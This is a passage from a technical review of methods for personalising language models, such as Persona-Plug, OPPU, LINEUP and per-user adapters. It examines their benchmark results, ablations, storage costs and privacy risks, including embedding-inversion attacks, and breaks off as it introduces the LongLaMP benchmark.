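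Liu and colleagues report improvements of 1.4 to 35.8 per cent over RSPG-Post. These are relative gains. Accuracy on movie tags, for example, rose from 0.416 to 0.565 on the validation set, which is 14.9 points, or 35.8 per cent of 0.416. The table shows the relative gain on every measure, recomputed from the published scores. For MAE and RMSE, a gain is a reduction in error.

| Measure | Gain on validation set | Gain on test set |
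|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| Movie tags, F1 | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Ratings, MAE | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Ratings, RMSE | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Titles, ROUGE-1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Titles, ROUGE-L | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Tweets, ROUGE-L | 16.3% | 18.3% |

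Both ends of the claimed range match validation figures. The range omits the largest gain, 48.7 per cent for F1 on movie tags, and the smallest, 0.9 per cent for RMSE. This is probably a result of revisions to the paper. The main results table in the first version had only validation scores, and an appendix gave the range on the test sets as 1.5 to 30.0 per cent. The published version moved the test scores into the main table but kept the original claimed range. Since the range omits the smallest gain as well as the largest, this looks more like an oversight than an attempt to exaggerate.

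RSPG-Post isn't always the strongest competing method either. On the title task's test set, Persona-Plug improved on the best retrieval methods by only 0.8 per cent. On the citation task's validation set, ROPG-RL beat Persona-Plug by 0.682 to 0.680.

### What the ablations reveal about the weights

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on the validation sets.

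When they replaced the request-dependent weights with a plain average, hardly anything changed. Accuracy on movie tags went from 0.5652 to 0.5644, a difference of about one film in 1,410, although F1 fell a little more, from 0.501 to 0.492. On citations the difference was about two questions in 1,500. On tweets, the plain average scored slightly higher, 0.5351 against 0.5338. (The main results table gives the full model 0.536 on tweets, so the two tables disagree by more than the effect in question.)

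Keeping only the four items with the largest weights did more damage:

| Task and metric | All items | Top four items | RSPG-Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, accuracy | 0.680 | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| LaMP-2, accuracy | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.416 |
| LaMP-3, MAE (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| LaMP-4, ROUGE-1 | 0.216 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| LaMP-5, ROUGE-1 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| LaMP-7, ROUGE-1 | 0.534 | 0.530 | 0.468 |

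Together, these results suggest that the weights on movie tags are fairly flat, since dropping all but four items made a large difference and averaging everything made little. This may be because BGE models usually produce vectors of length 1. If both encoders do so here, every dot product lies between −1 and 1, so no item can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a history of 185 items, even a perfect match would then get less than 4 per cent of the total weight.

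Persona-Plug therefore seems to work less like soft retrieval than its formula implies. This partly supports Liu and colleagues' main argument, because a broad average of the history was more useful than its closest items. When they increased the number of items from two to eight, scores kept rising, and using the whole history was better still on every task except tweets. Tweet histories average only 16 items, so selecting from them discards less.

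However, using the whole history doesn't explain most of Persona-Plug's lead over retrieval. When limited to four items, the same number that RSPG-Post uses, Persona-Plug still scored 0.492 on movie tags, compared with 0.416 for RSPG-Post, and it kept nearly all its advantage on tweets. Its lead disappeared only on headlines.

Removing the instruction embedding lowered accuracy on movie tags from 0.565 to 0.551. Most other measures worsened slightly, but the rating errors fell a little.

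Liu and colleagues also combined the embedding with retrieval by placing the text of the closest past item before the embedding and retraining. The combination helped on five tasks but hurt on movie tags. The clearest benefit was on ratings, where MAE fell from 0.231 to 0.215. Scores rose from 0.680 to 0.687 on citations and from 0.216 to 0.220 on headlines. If the weights are as flat as they seem, a single relevant text plausibly restores detail that the embedding averaged away.

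Finally, they divided users into three equal groups by length of history. ROUGE-1 on titles was 0.474 for short histories, 0.482 for medium ones and 0.499 for long ones, and RMSE on ratings fell from 0.548 to 0.531 to 0.522. They conclude that longer histories give the method more information. This may be right, but they don't report how the model does on each group without any history, and people who write a lot may simply be easier to predict. Salemi and Zamani found that the benefit of retrieval tended to shrink as histories grew, and a method that averages the whole history might avoid that problem.

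### The missing control

Persona-Plug differs from the retrieval systems in two ways. It gives the language model a vector representing the user's history, and it trains that vector, along with the instruction embedding, on examples of the task. Training the instruction embedding without the user embedding would separate these effects, but Liu and colleagues did not report such a test.

The omission matters because a single trained vector can improve a large frozen model's performance considerably without any information about individuals. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained vectors to go before the input of frozen T5 models, the family FlanT5 comes from. Smaller models needed many vectors, but the 11-billion-parameter model, the same size as FlanT5-XXL, gave strong results on a set of language-understanding tasks with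 just one.

Liu and colleagues offer an indirect answer. Persona-Plug without the instruction embedding still beats the retrieval methods, so they attribute most of the improvement to the user embedding. But the user embedding can carry general information about the task as well. Suppose the projector learns to add the same vector **b** to every item it converts. The weights add up to 1, so **b** passes into the user embedding unchanged:

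Σᵢ wᵢ(**b** + **v**ᵢ) = **b** + Σᵢ wᵢ**v**ᵢ.

Here **v**ᵢ is the part that differs between items. Every user then receives **b**, which can do the job of the missing instruction embedding.

LaMP's original experiments give a rough idea of what training on the task can achieve. A model with only 250 million weights, fine-tuned on movie tagging without user history, reached an accuracy of 0.506 on the time-based test set. The frozen FlanT5-XXL scored 0.359 without history, and Persona-Plug scored 0.559. Much of Persona-Plug's 20-point gain over the frozen model may therefore come from learning how people use these 15 tags. On citations, the small model scored 0.628 without history, the frozen FlanT5-XXL 0.502 and Persona-Plug 0.700. Task training explains less of the result on tweets, where the small model scored 0.462 and Persona-Plug 0.537.

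The small model's results also show that the choice of baselines matters. With 16 retrieved items, the model scored 0.661 on movie tags, well above Persona-Plug. One such model serves every user, so it needs no per-user tuning. Persona-Plug did better on headlines, titles and tweets, at least partly because its language model is much larger.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on a similar design. Like Persona-Plug, their system uses a frozen BGE encoder for the history, a trainable one for the request and a frozen language model, here Qwen2.5-3B. It compresses six history items into eight vectors and feeds these into the model's inner layers as well as its prompt. They tested it on the older, news version of LaMP-2, in which the model assigns an article to one of 15 categories.

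| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User's own history | 0.794 |
| History of a similar user | 0.758 |
| History of a random user | 0.692 |
| Same trained system, history hidden at test time | 0.745 |
| Separate system, trained without history | 0.771 |

The user's own history adds 2.3 points of accuracy compared with a system trained without one. Hiding the history at test time lowers accuracy by 4.8 points, but much of that drop occurs because the system has learned to expect a history. Using a stranger's history makes accuracy much worse, mainly because it is about other subjects. A list of six category labels, without any article text, reproduces 86 per cent of the gap between the user's own history and a stranger's.

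Romanova and colleagues then tested people whose data was not used in training. The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's fell from 3.2 points to 0.65 (95 per cent interval −1.1 to 2.2). All of Persona-Plug's published scores come from the time-based split, in which the same people appear in training and testing, so they don't measure how well it would work for a new user.

A small pilot on movie tags, the task with Persona-Plug's largest gain, is even less encouraging. On 692 requests from new users, accuracy was 0.500 with their own history, 0.501 with a similar user's, 0.496 with a random user's and 0.451 with none. This was one training run of a different system, so it can't show whether Persona-Plug behaves the same way. But it is consistent with the view that example films and tags mostly help with the task, whoever supplied them. Other groups' later results are also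 mixed. In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), for instance, history vectors without retrieved text left ROUGE-1 on book data at 0.291.

### Older models

Liu and colleagues tested Persona-Plug with FlanT5-XXL, which dates from 2022, and Llama 2, from 2023. They conclude that it improves with the size of the language model, but their scores don't always rise with model size. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters beat the 11-billion FlanT5-XXL on movie tags, by 0.585 to 0.565, but lost to the 3-billion version of FlanT5 on ratings, titles and tweets. Replacing the encoder, BGE-base, with Contriever made little difference to FlanT5-XXL but lowered Llama 2's accuracy on citations from 0.663 to 0.611.

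With these models, Liu and colleagues limited the language model's input to 256 tokens, too few for a user's whole history, which a current model could read as text. They compared the single vector with four retrieved items, so it remains unknown whether the vector represents the whole history better than the full text does. A stronger model would probably also need less help with the tasks, which could shrink the part of the gain that comes from task training.

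### Cost compared with per-user tuning

Liu and colleagues put Persona-Plug's requirements on LaMP at about 100 hours of computing and 150 gigabytes of storage, roughly a hundredth of the 10,000 hours and 18 terabytes for per-user tuning. But the figures aren't directly comparable. Salemi and Zamani's totals for per-user tuning cover 37,560 adapters, which they trained for seven tasks in four sizes to find which size worked best. Persona-Plug's totals cover six tasks. An operator would choose one size, and the smallest takes up 55 megabytes per user, so even 37,560 adapters of that size would need only about 2 terabytes.

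Persona-Plug still needs much less storage than per-user adapters, and the saving grows with the number of users. Because the embedding depends on the request, the operator has to store a vector for every history item, not just one per user. At two bytes per number, 185 items of 768 numbers take about 284 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the smallest adapter. A million users would need about 0.3 terabytes, compared with 55 for adapters. New users require no further training, and each request adds only a couple of vectors to the prompt, whereas retrieval adds several texts.

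Salemi and Zamani found that per-user tuning improved on the unpersonalised model by only 1.07 per cent on average, compared with 14.92 per cent for retrieval.

### Does the embedding protect the user's text?

Liu and colleagues also say that Persona-Plug "alleviates or even solves" the risk of privacy leaks, because users' old texts would stay on their own devices. The provider would release the encoders and projector, and users would compute their own embeddings and upload only those.

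Uploading the user embedding once isn't enough, because every request needs a different one. The user's device would have to store the item vectors, run the input encoder and send a new embedding each time. Alternatively, the user could upload all the item vectors and let the server weight them, but this would expose each item separately. The plain-average version would avoid the problem with little loss of accuracy, since its embedding stays the same for every request.

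A more serious objection is that a vector can reveal the text it encodes. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) built a system called Vec2Text to recover that text. It makes a guess, runs the guess through the same encoder, compares the resulting vector with the target, and revises the guess to bring the two vectors closer. After up to 50 rounds, with several candidate texts considered in each, it recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. From short clinical notes with invented patient names, it recovered 89 per cent of full names.

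Longer texts are harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, the attack exactly recovered 61 per cent of passages of about 32 tokens but 8 per cent of those averaging 81 tokens, though it still recovered many of their words. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the attack on newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With only five rounds and a simpler search, the attack recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related requests from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalisation.

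Vec2Text requires access to the encoder, which Persona-Plug's provider would have because it released the encoder. A provider is a realistic attacker in other respects too. In *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied attacks by a provider and reconstructed users' inputs from vectors inside Llama 2 and another language model.

These attacks work on the vectors of single texts, whereas a Persona-Plug embedding mixes many. If 185 reviews have similar weights, recovering any one of them word for word seems unlikely. Mixing gives less protection to people with short histories, and none to someone with only one past item, because that item has a weight of 1 and the embedding is just its converted vector. In principle, a provider could also collect embeddings from many requests and try to separate the items, because each embedding is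 a different mixture of the same vectors.

Averaging also does little to hide general facts about a person. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) describes how vectors can expose sensitive attributes that the original data don't state openly, and how an attacker might use them to identify an anonymous author. A user embedding is meant to preserve a person's habits and interests, so one that works well probably reveals them to the provider.

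Persona-Plug fails Salemi and Zamani's stricter privacy test, which requires that no other user's information contribute to a person's model. It trains its input encoder and projector on all users' texts, so someone must supply those texts before the system can be built. The experiments avoid this problem because LaMP's data are public, but a commercial service would still face it.

Adding random noise to the vectors may help. In Morris and colleagues' tests, a small amount cut the quality of the reconstructed text to 13 per cent of its original score but made the vectors only 2 per cent less useful for search. Persona-Plug might tolerate noise less well, because its language model has to generate text from the vector. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) instead has the server draft text and the user's device revise it using retrieved items. The history can then stay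 on the device, but the model that revises the text must be small enough to run there.

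## Learned user vectors and per-user weights

Salemi and Zamani calculate that a separate copy of FlanT5-XXL for each user would take up 45 gigabytes. At the other extreme, LINEUP, a method from October 2026, fits only eight numbers to each user, which take up 16 bytes. Persona-Plug's vector of 4,096 numbers is near the small end of this range, and per-user adapters are in the middle. The methods that store the least per user work because they put most of what they learn into parts that all users share.

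### Other ways to build a user vector

Persona-Plug merges a user's history into one vector before the language model processes the request. User-LLM, a system by Ning and colleagues, feeds the history in through cross-attention instead. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, an encoder trained by self-supervision first turns past interactions into vectors. For each token, cross-attention then weights these vectors by how well they match the token and adds the mix to the model's internal vectors. The model can therefore draw on an old review that mentions lids when writing a sentence about a kettle's lid, and on a review about prices in the next sentence. The drawback is that the model needs extra layers.

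A vector computed from someone's reviews may mostly reflect what the reviews were about. DEP, a method by Qiu, Shi and colleagues, tries to remove the subject by comparing each user with peers who dealt with similar content. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, one for the product and one for the warmth of the tone. A blunt buyer's review of a kettle is encoded as (0.9, 0.2), and other people's reviews of it average (0.9, 0.6). Subtracting the average gives (0, −0.4), which removes the product and keeps the bluntness. DEP then compresses this difference with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a vector by a few strong features. The method suits product reviews, but for private emails and chats there are no obvious peers to compare with.

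### Optimising the vector through the model

If a user vector works badly, either no vector could represent the person or the encoder failed to find the right one. *Personality Latents* separates these explanations with a method called PL, which doesn't rely on an encoder during training. Each person in the training data gets 128 numbers that start out random. A small network converts these numbers into 24 vectors and places them before the prompt of a frozen Qwen2.5-3B model. Training adjusts the 128 numbers so that the model assigns a higher probability to the person's posts.

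Training could still settle on one helpful set of vectors for everybody, a possibility that Persona-Plug's experiments left open. PL therefore adds the penalty

max(0, 0.15 − L(other) + L(own)),

where L(own) is the loss on a post with its writer's vector and L(other) is the loss with somebody else's. If these are 2.90 and 2.95, the writer's own vector is better by only 0.05, so the penalty is 0.10.

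An encoder estimates the vector for a new person, and 60 steps of optimisation on that person's posts can then refine it. This takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

The tests used 360 people who were not in the training data. The model answered neutral questions about everyday situations and interview questions designed to bring out a trait, such as what the person does in the first ten minutes of a party where they know one guest. Classifiers trained on real posts then estimated personality from the answers. The table gives results for the Myers–Briggs type indicator (MBTI), which sorts people on four either-or scales such as introvert or extravert. AUC is the probability that someone with a trait gets a higher score than someone without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

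| Information given to the model | AUC, neutral questions | AUC, interview questions |
|---|---|---|
| PL vector, refined | 0.754 | 0.782 |
| PL vector from the encoder alone | 0.649 | 0.729 |
| Persona-Plug vector | 0.661 | 0.632 |
| DEP vector | 0.634 | 0.643 |
| Five of the person's posts | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's PL vector | 0.499 | 0.468 |

The researchers rebuilt Persona-Plug and DEP with the same post embeddings, training budget and penalty. Comparing users with their peers gave DEP no clear advantage over Persona-Plug. PL's encoder also did no better than Persona-Plug on neutral questions, so most of PL's lead there came from the refinement.

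The success is limited to MBTI, where the labels were the types forum users had listed beside their names. Two other data sets used the Big Five, a personality model with stronger psychometric support. No method did well on either, with AUC below 0.61 on one and correlations below 0.21 on the other.

PL's vectors can also transfer between models to some extent. With a new connecting network, Llama 3.1 reached an AUC of 0.592 using vectors learned with Qwen, compared with 0.492 when each person had someone else's vector (95 per cent interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.198). This would help an operator who replaces its language model, because an adapter only fits the model it was trained on.

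### When the user asks for a different style

*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a requested style can override the personal habits that existing methods have learned, for example when the blunt reviewer asks for a warm, humorous review. The paper's method, PsPLUG, tries to learn what is distinctive about a user separately from the requested style.

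During training, the unpersonalised model writes a text that follows the style instruction. PsPLUG compares it with what the user really wrote. For any text *y*, it computes

r(y) = log P(y | request, style, user) − log P(y | request, style),

which is how much the user's vector raises the probability of that text. Training increases r for the user's text relative to r for the generic one. Afterwards, the operator can multiply the user's vector by a number α: zero switches personalisation off, and values above one strengthen it.

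This training signal teaches the system to prefer a blunt text even when the instruction asks for a warm one, because the user wrote the real review without being asked for warmth. ROUGE has the same flaw, because output that follows the instruction matches the blunt reference text less closely. Song and colleagues therefore also had judges rate how well the outputs followed the style. On the tweet task, PsPLUG scored highest for all four styles they tried (warm, critical, concise and elaborative). Whoever sets α still has to choose how far a person's habits should give way to an instruction.

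### One adapter per user

A rank-8 LoRA adapter, whose thin matrices are 8 numbers across, holds 65,536 numbers for each 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers, so adapting two such matrices in each layer takes 4.19 million numbers (32 × 2 × 65,536). This is about 0.06 per cent of the model's 7 billion weights and takes up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give each user an adapter of this kind in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. Their method, OPPU (One PEFT Per User), first trains Llama 2 on the task with other people's data, then freezes the result and trains a separate adapter on one user's history. If the history doesn't match the task, as when the task is to reword tweets but the history contains only the original tweets, the adapter learns to predict the next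 word in the user's history.

An adapter can pick up habits spread across a user's whole history. One user often tagged films "based on a book". The retrieved films didn't show this habit and the model answered wrongly, but with OPPU it gave the right tag.

The main test used the 100 people with the longest histories. Every column uses a Llama 2 model trained on the task with other people's data. For the two columns with retrieved items, the model's training prompts also contained retrieved history.

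| Task and metric | No history | Four retrieved items | OPPU alone | OPPU and four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Ratings, MAE (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
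| Titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The improvement over earlier methods, which Tan and colleagues emphasise, comes mostly when OPPU's adapter is combined with retrieval. On its own, the adapter beat retrieval of four items only on ratings and titles. Some of the gaps are tiny. On citations, the scores of 0.683 and 0.691 differ by one question in 123.

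Adapters have a clearer advantage when nothing in the history resembles the request. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the 100 old items least similar to each request. With one retrieved item, accuracy on citations fell from 0.659 to 0.626, while OPPU's stayed at 0.683. On titles, retrieval dropped to the level of using no history, and OPPU kept a small lead. Retrieval still did better on tweets, scoring 0.543 to OPPU's 0.528.

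### Why another comparison found almost no benefit

Salemi and Zamani found that per-user adapters did little by themselves, and that adding them to retrieval raised its average gain only from 14.92 to 15.98 per cent. Their test was harder than OPPU's, because they added the adapters to FlanT5-XXL without first training the model on the tasks, and they tested ordinary users. The average product-rating history had 185 items, compared with 960 for OPPU's test users.

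The training data also didn't always suit the task. For citations, each adapter was trained to generate a researcher's abstracts from their titles, but was tested on identifying which of two papers the researcher had cited, so it's not surprising that accuracy barely moved. The largest gain was on email subjects, where ROUGE-1 rose from 0.335 to 0.343. Salemi and Zamani suggest that this is because the private emails were probably not in FlanT5's training data, whereas much of LaMP's public data may have been. Retrieval still scored far higher on this task, at 0.433.

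On five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories. Scholarly titles were an exception. In 17 of the 18 cases where the adapter made a title worse, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their history, so the adapter had probably learned from their co-authors' prose.

OPPU's focus on very active users doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A later study, *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024), used 100 randomly chosen users and again started from a task-trained Llama 2. On movie tags and ratings, OPPU alone did better than retrieving a single item, but it did worse on citations, headlines, titles and tweets. For writing tasks, retrieval therefore seems the better choice for most people if an operator can use only one of the two methods.

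### Building adapters from shared parts

OPPU needs about 20 minutes of training and 17 megabytes of storage per user for product ratings (the adapter's 4.19 million numbers at four bytes each). The same study by Tan and colleagues introduces Per-Pcs, a method that uses fewer resources and assembles a new user's adapter from other users' adapters.

Per-Pcs sorts users into 50 groups and trains an adapter for the most active person in each. It cuts these adapters into pieces, one pair of matrices for each adapted layer, and learns a gate vector for every piece. To serve a new user, the system runs the user's history through the model. At each layer it compares the model's internal vectors with the gates, keeps the best-matching pieces and adds them up:

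ΔW = Σₛ wₛBₛAₛ,

where wₛ is the weight given to the piece from person *s*. The new user needs no training, and the operator stores only the choice of pieces and their weights. Tan and colleagues report 99.28 per cent of OPPU's average performance on the labelling tasks with a seventh of the computation and a thirty-eighth of the storage.

Another approach is to generate the adapter with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) does this with a method called *Profile-to-PEFT*. A frozen encoder turns a text about the user into a vector. The hypernetwork combines this vector with learned codes for each layer and each matrix, and outputs A and B in a single pass.

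*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) includes one adapter trained for all users as a control, which Persona-Plug's experiments lacked. The mean scores below are for a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with rank-4 adapters.

| Set-up | Mean score | Users who did better than with the shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 23.12 | – |
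| One shared adapter | 33.06 | – |
| Shared adapter and the user's own examples in the prompt | 32.57 | 37% |
| Adapter trained for each user | 33.27 | 60% |
| Adapter generated for each user | 34.08 | 77% |

The shared adapter accounts for 9.9 of the 11 points gained, and personalisation accounts for the rest. On a second measure, where lower is better, generated adapters helped only 40 per cent of users, while trained ones helped all users. The evidence that generated adapters are better than trained ones is therefore mixed, but on the main score both improve only slightly on ordinary task training.

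CARD uses an adapter for each group of similar users and leaves the individual differences to the moment of writing. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, give each user a short vector **λ**. When the model is about to choose a token, a shared matrix P condenses its internal state **h**, the user's vector strengthens or weakens each part of the result, and another shared matrix U turns this into changes to the scores of the likeliest tokens:

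new scores = group scores + βU(P**h** ⊙ **λ**).

⊙ means multiplying the vectors number by number, and β sets the strength. If the blunt buyer's vector favours short, critical wording, "leaks" might become more likely than "unfortunately" as the next word. CARD learns the vectors by comparing the user's real text with the group model's attempt at the same request, always treating the real text as preferred. It assigns a new user to the nearest group and estimates their vector from their history.

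With Qwen3-8B, CARD raised ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.146 to 0.218, compared with 0.178 for the better of two retrieval baselines. It still scored 0.207 without the group adapter, but only 0.148 without the user vector. Removing the vector presumably also disables the matrices P and U, so this drop is not clear evidence that the vector itself produces nearly all the gain. All users share these matrices, which could have learned how human headlines differ from the model's. Swapping vectors between users would show how much of the gain is personal. The group adapter had a larger effect on human ratings than on ROUGE, raising scores for headlines by 72.7 per cent over the unpersonalised model.

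### How much of an adapter is personal?

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) measured how much separately trained OPPU adapters have in common in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*. They took 32 directions from one group of users' adapters, in a layer output with 4,096 dimensions. These directions accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the changes made by other users' adapters, measured by squared size, compared with 0.8 per cent for random directions. Part of the overlap is unrelated to individual users, because directions from randomly regrouped data also covered a substantial share. Real users' directions covered 14 to 21 percentage points more. Much of each private adapter's capacity is evidently used for things that other people's adapters have also learned.

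LINEUP, their method, learns a bank of 32 small adapters, called factors, from many users at once. A new user's history gives each factor a score and selects some candidates. The current request adjusts the scores, and the best four factors are combined for that request. Finally, eight numbers **c**, fitted to the user's history, correct the model's internal vectors:

**h**′ = **h** + aV**c**,

where V is a shared matrix and *a* determines which tokens the correction applies to.

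Sui and colleagues followed OPPU's test procedure with Llama 2 and averaged three runs.

| Task and metric | Task training only | Retrieval | OPPU | Per-Pcs | Profile-to-PEFT | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.503 | 0.521 | 0.645 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | – | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| Ratings, MAE (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
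| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
| Titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.522 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

LINEUP came first on every task. OPPU looks stronger against retrieval here than in its own paper, perhaps because the retrieval baseline was weaker. Most of the baseline's scores are close to those that OPPU's developers got with one retrieved item instead of four. Per-Pcs scored far below OPPU on movie tagging. These test users have very long histories, which probably favours an adapter trained on one user's data over one assembled from pieces of other users' adapters.

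Most of LINEUP's personalisation comes from choosing factors based on the user's history, and the eight fitted numbers contribute little. Without any correction, accuracy on movie tags was 0.634. A correction estimated directly from the history raised it to 0.639, and fitting the eight numbers raised it to 0.645. When the system chose candidate factors at random instead of by the user's history, accuracy fell to 0.497.

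LINEUP's accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.585 when the request no longer influenced the choice of factors. On the same task, Persona-Plug's request-dependent weights made almost no difference, possibly because they can only blend old items in different proportions, whereas LINEUP's weights can change how the model processes the request.

### Other groups' tests of Persona-Plug

Persona-Plug's largest gains in its own paper were on movie tags and tweets, but these nearly vanished when Song and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B for the PsPLUG study. Accuracy on movie tags was 0.382, against 0.375 without user history, and ROUGE-1 on tweets was 0.502, against 0.497. Persona-Plug helped more on ratings, where it cut the error from 0.516 to 0.339, and on titles, where it raised ROUGE-1 from 0.426 to 0.462.

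It also beat BM25 retrieval on five of the six tasks, but this comparison may overstate its advantage. Retrieval scored 0.441 on citations, which is worse than guessing between two papers, so the prompts may have been faulty.

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation methods with only one to eight examples from each user. One of its four benchmarks, PersonaMem, tests whether a model's responses suit preferences implied by earlier interactions. The table shows a judged score for how personal the content was. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 5.01 without personalisation.

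| Method | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 4.87 | 5.51 | 6.07 | 6.39 |
| LoRA adapter | 5.97 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 6.40 |
| Persona-Plug | 5.17 | 5.19 | 5.53 | 5.88 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 5.74 | 5.70 | 5.51 | 6.37 |
| LatentPersonal | 6.14 | 6.27 | 6.35 | 6.42 |

With one or two examples, Persona-Plug was hardly better than the untuned model. It improved with more examples, but at eight it had the lowest score of the five methods. Putting the eight examples in the prompt worked almost as well as any other method, so training mattered most when there were very few examples.

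Chen and colleagues developed the winning method, LatentPersonal, themselves. It gives every user the same two LoRA matrices and inserts a personal vector **z** between them, so that ΔW = B diag(**z**) A. Each number in **z** scales one shared direction, and an encoder estimates the vector from the examples.

These results show that Persona-Plug's original lead on LaMP doesn't carry over to every model and task, but they don't refute the case for the method, which was designed to summarise long histories. On HiCUPID, another of the benchmarks, it beat examples in the prompt at every number tested, by 5.15 to 3.85 with one example and by 5.95 to 5.52 with eight. All of these tests also come from groups promoting a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own system than to tune Persona-Plug.

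### Storage, new users and deletion

The table compares what an operator keeps for each user, leaving out the parts that everyone shares.

| Method | Stored for each user | Approximate size | Work for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEUP | 8 fitted numbers | 16 bytes | Fit 8 numbers |
| PL | 128 numbers | 256 bytes | Run an encoder; optionally refine for 30 seconds |
| Persona-Plug | A 768-number vector for each item | 284 kilobytes for 185 items | Encode the history |
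| Per-Pcs | A choice of pieces, with weights | 0.4 megabytes | Run the history through the model |
| OPPU | 4.19 million numbers | 8 to 17 megabytes | Train for about 20 minutes |
| A full model (FlanT5-XXL) | 11 billion numbers | 45 gigabytes | Fine-tune the whole model |

LINEUP's 16 bytes per user appear to leave out the 32 factor scores computed from the user's history. The operator must also store these scores, which would add only about 64 bytes, or keep the history to recompute them. Including the shared parts, LINEUP needs 151 megabytes for 1,024 users, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU. LINEUP takes less storage than OPPU once there are at least 17 users.

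Shared parts also help new users, because the system has already learned the common patterns. With a single past item, LINEUP reached an accuracy of 0.806 on news categories and OPPU reached 0.793, compared with 0.783 for task training alone. On HiCUPID, preparing the model for a user with one example took 0.37 seconds with LoRA training, 0.05 with Profile-to-PEFT and 0.02 with LatentPersonal.

Retrieval is the easiest method to keep up to date, since the operator only has to add a new review to the store. Persona-Plug needs to encode that one review. An OPPU adapter needs more training, and the user's old habits can conflict with new ones. Tan and colleagues list this conflict as a limitation, because OPPU trains on the entire history without filtering out parts that are no longer valid.

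Deleting a user's data is simple when everything about them is in one file. Deleting a single review is harder if an adapter was trained on it, because the adapter has to be retrained without it, whereas a retrieval system can remove the text and Persona-Plug can drop its vector. Deletion is harder still with shared components, because a user's data may have shaped a hypernetwork, a group adapter or a bank of factors that everyone else relies on. If one of Per-Pcs's 50 contributors withdraws, every adapter that uses their pieces has to be reassembled.

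Adapters can also memorise their training text. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* describes attempts to extract training data from three language models. Models tuned with small sets of added weights had lower privacy risks than models tuned in the standard way, but some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation. An adapter should therefore have the same protection as the messages it was trained on.

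A user can read and correct a text profile such as "prefers short answers, works as a nurse", but not a vector or an adapter. An operator with labelled examples can still extract information from them. In *Personality Latents*, simple classifiers predicted all four MBTI traits from the vectors of new people, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.74, even though the vectors were learned without personality labels.

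## Long-form personalised writing: the LongLaMP benchmark

The longest text a model has to write in LaMP is a tweet. Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) built LongLaMP to test longer writing, using emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts with average lengths from 93 to 305 tokens. They report that retrieving items from the user's history raises ROUGE-1 by 30 per cent on average. Most of this gain comes from emails, and without them the average is about 8 per cent.

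### What length adds

The formal task is the same as in LaMP, except that the target text is several sentences or paragraphs long. A 300-token review shows more of a writer's habits than a headline does, including how they open and sign off, how they order their points and how long their paragraphs are. The model has to keep up these habits to the end, and it can also drift off topic, for example by turning a review of one kettle into general advice about kettles.

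Longer texts also need more detail. If the buyer supplies a rating and the line "boils fast but the lid sticks", that is enough for a two-sentence review, but a three-paragraph review has to include when the lid sticks and what the buyer did about it. The model must find such details in the buyer's history or make them up.

### The four tasks

| Task | Source | Input | Average output | Average history |
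|---|---|---|---|---|
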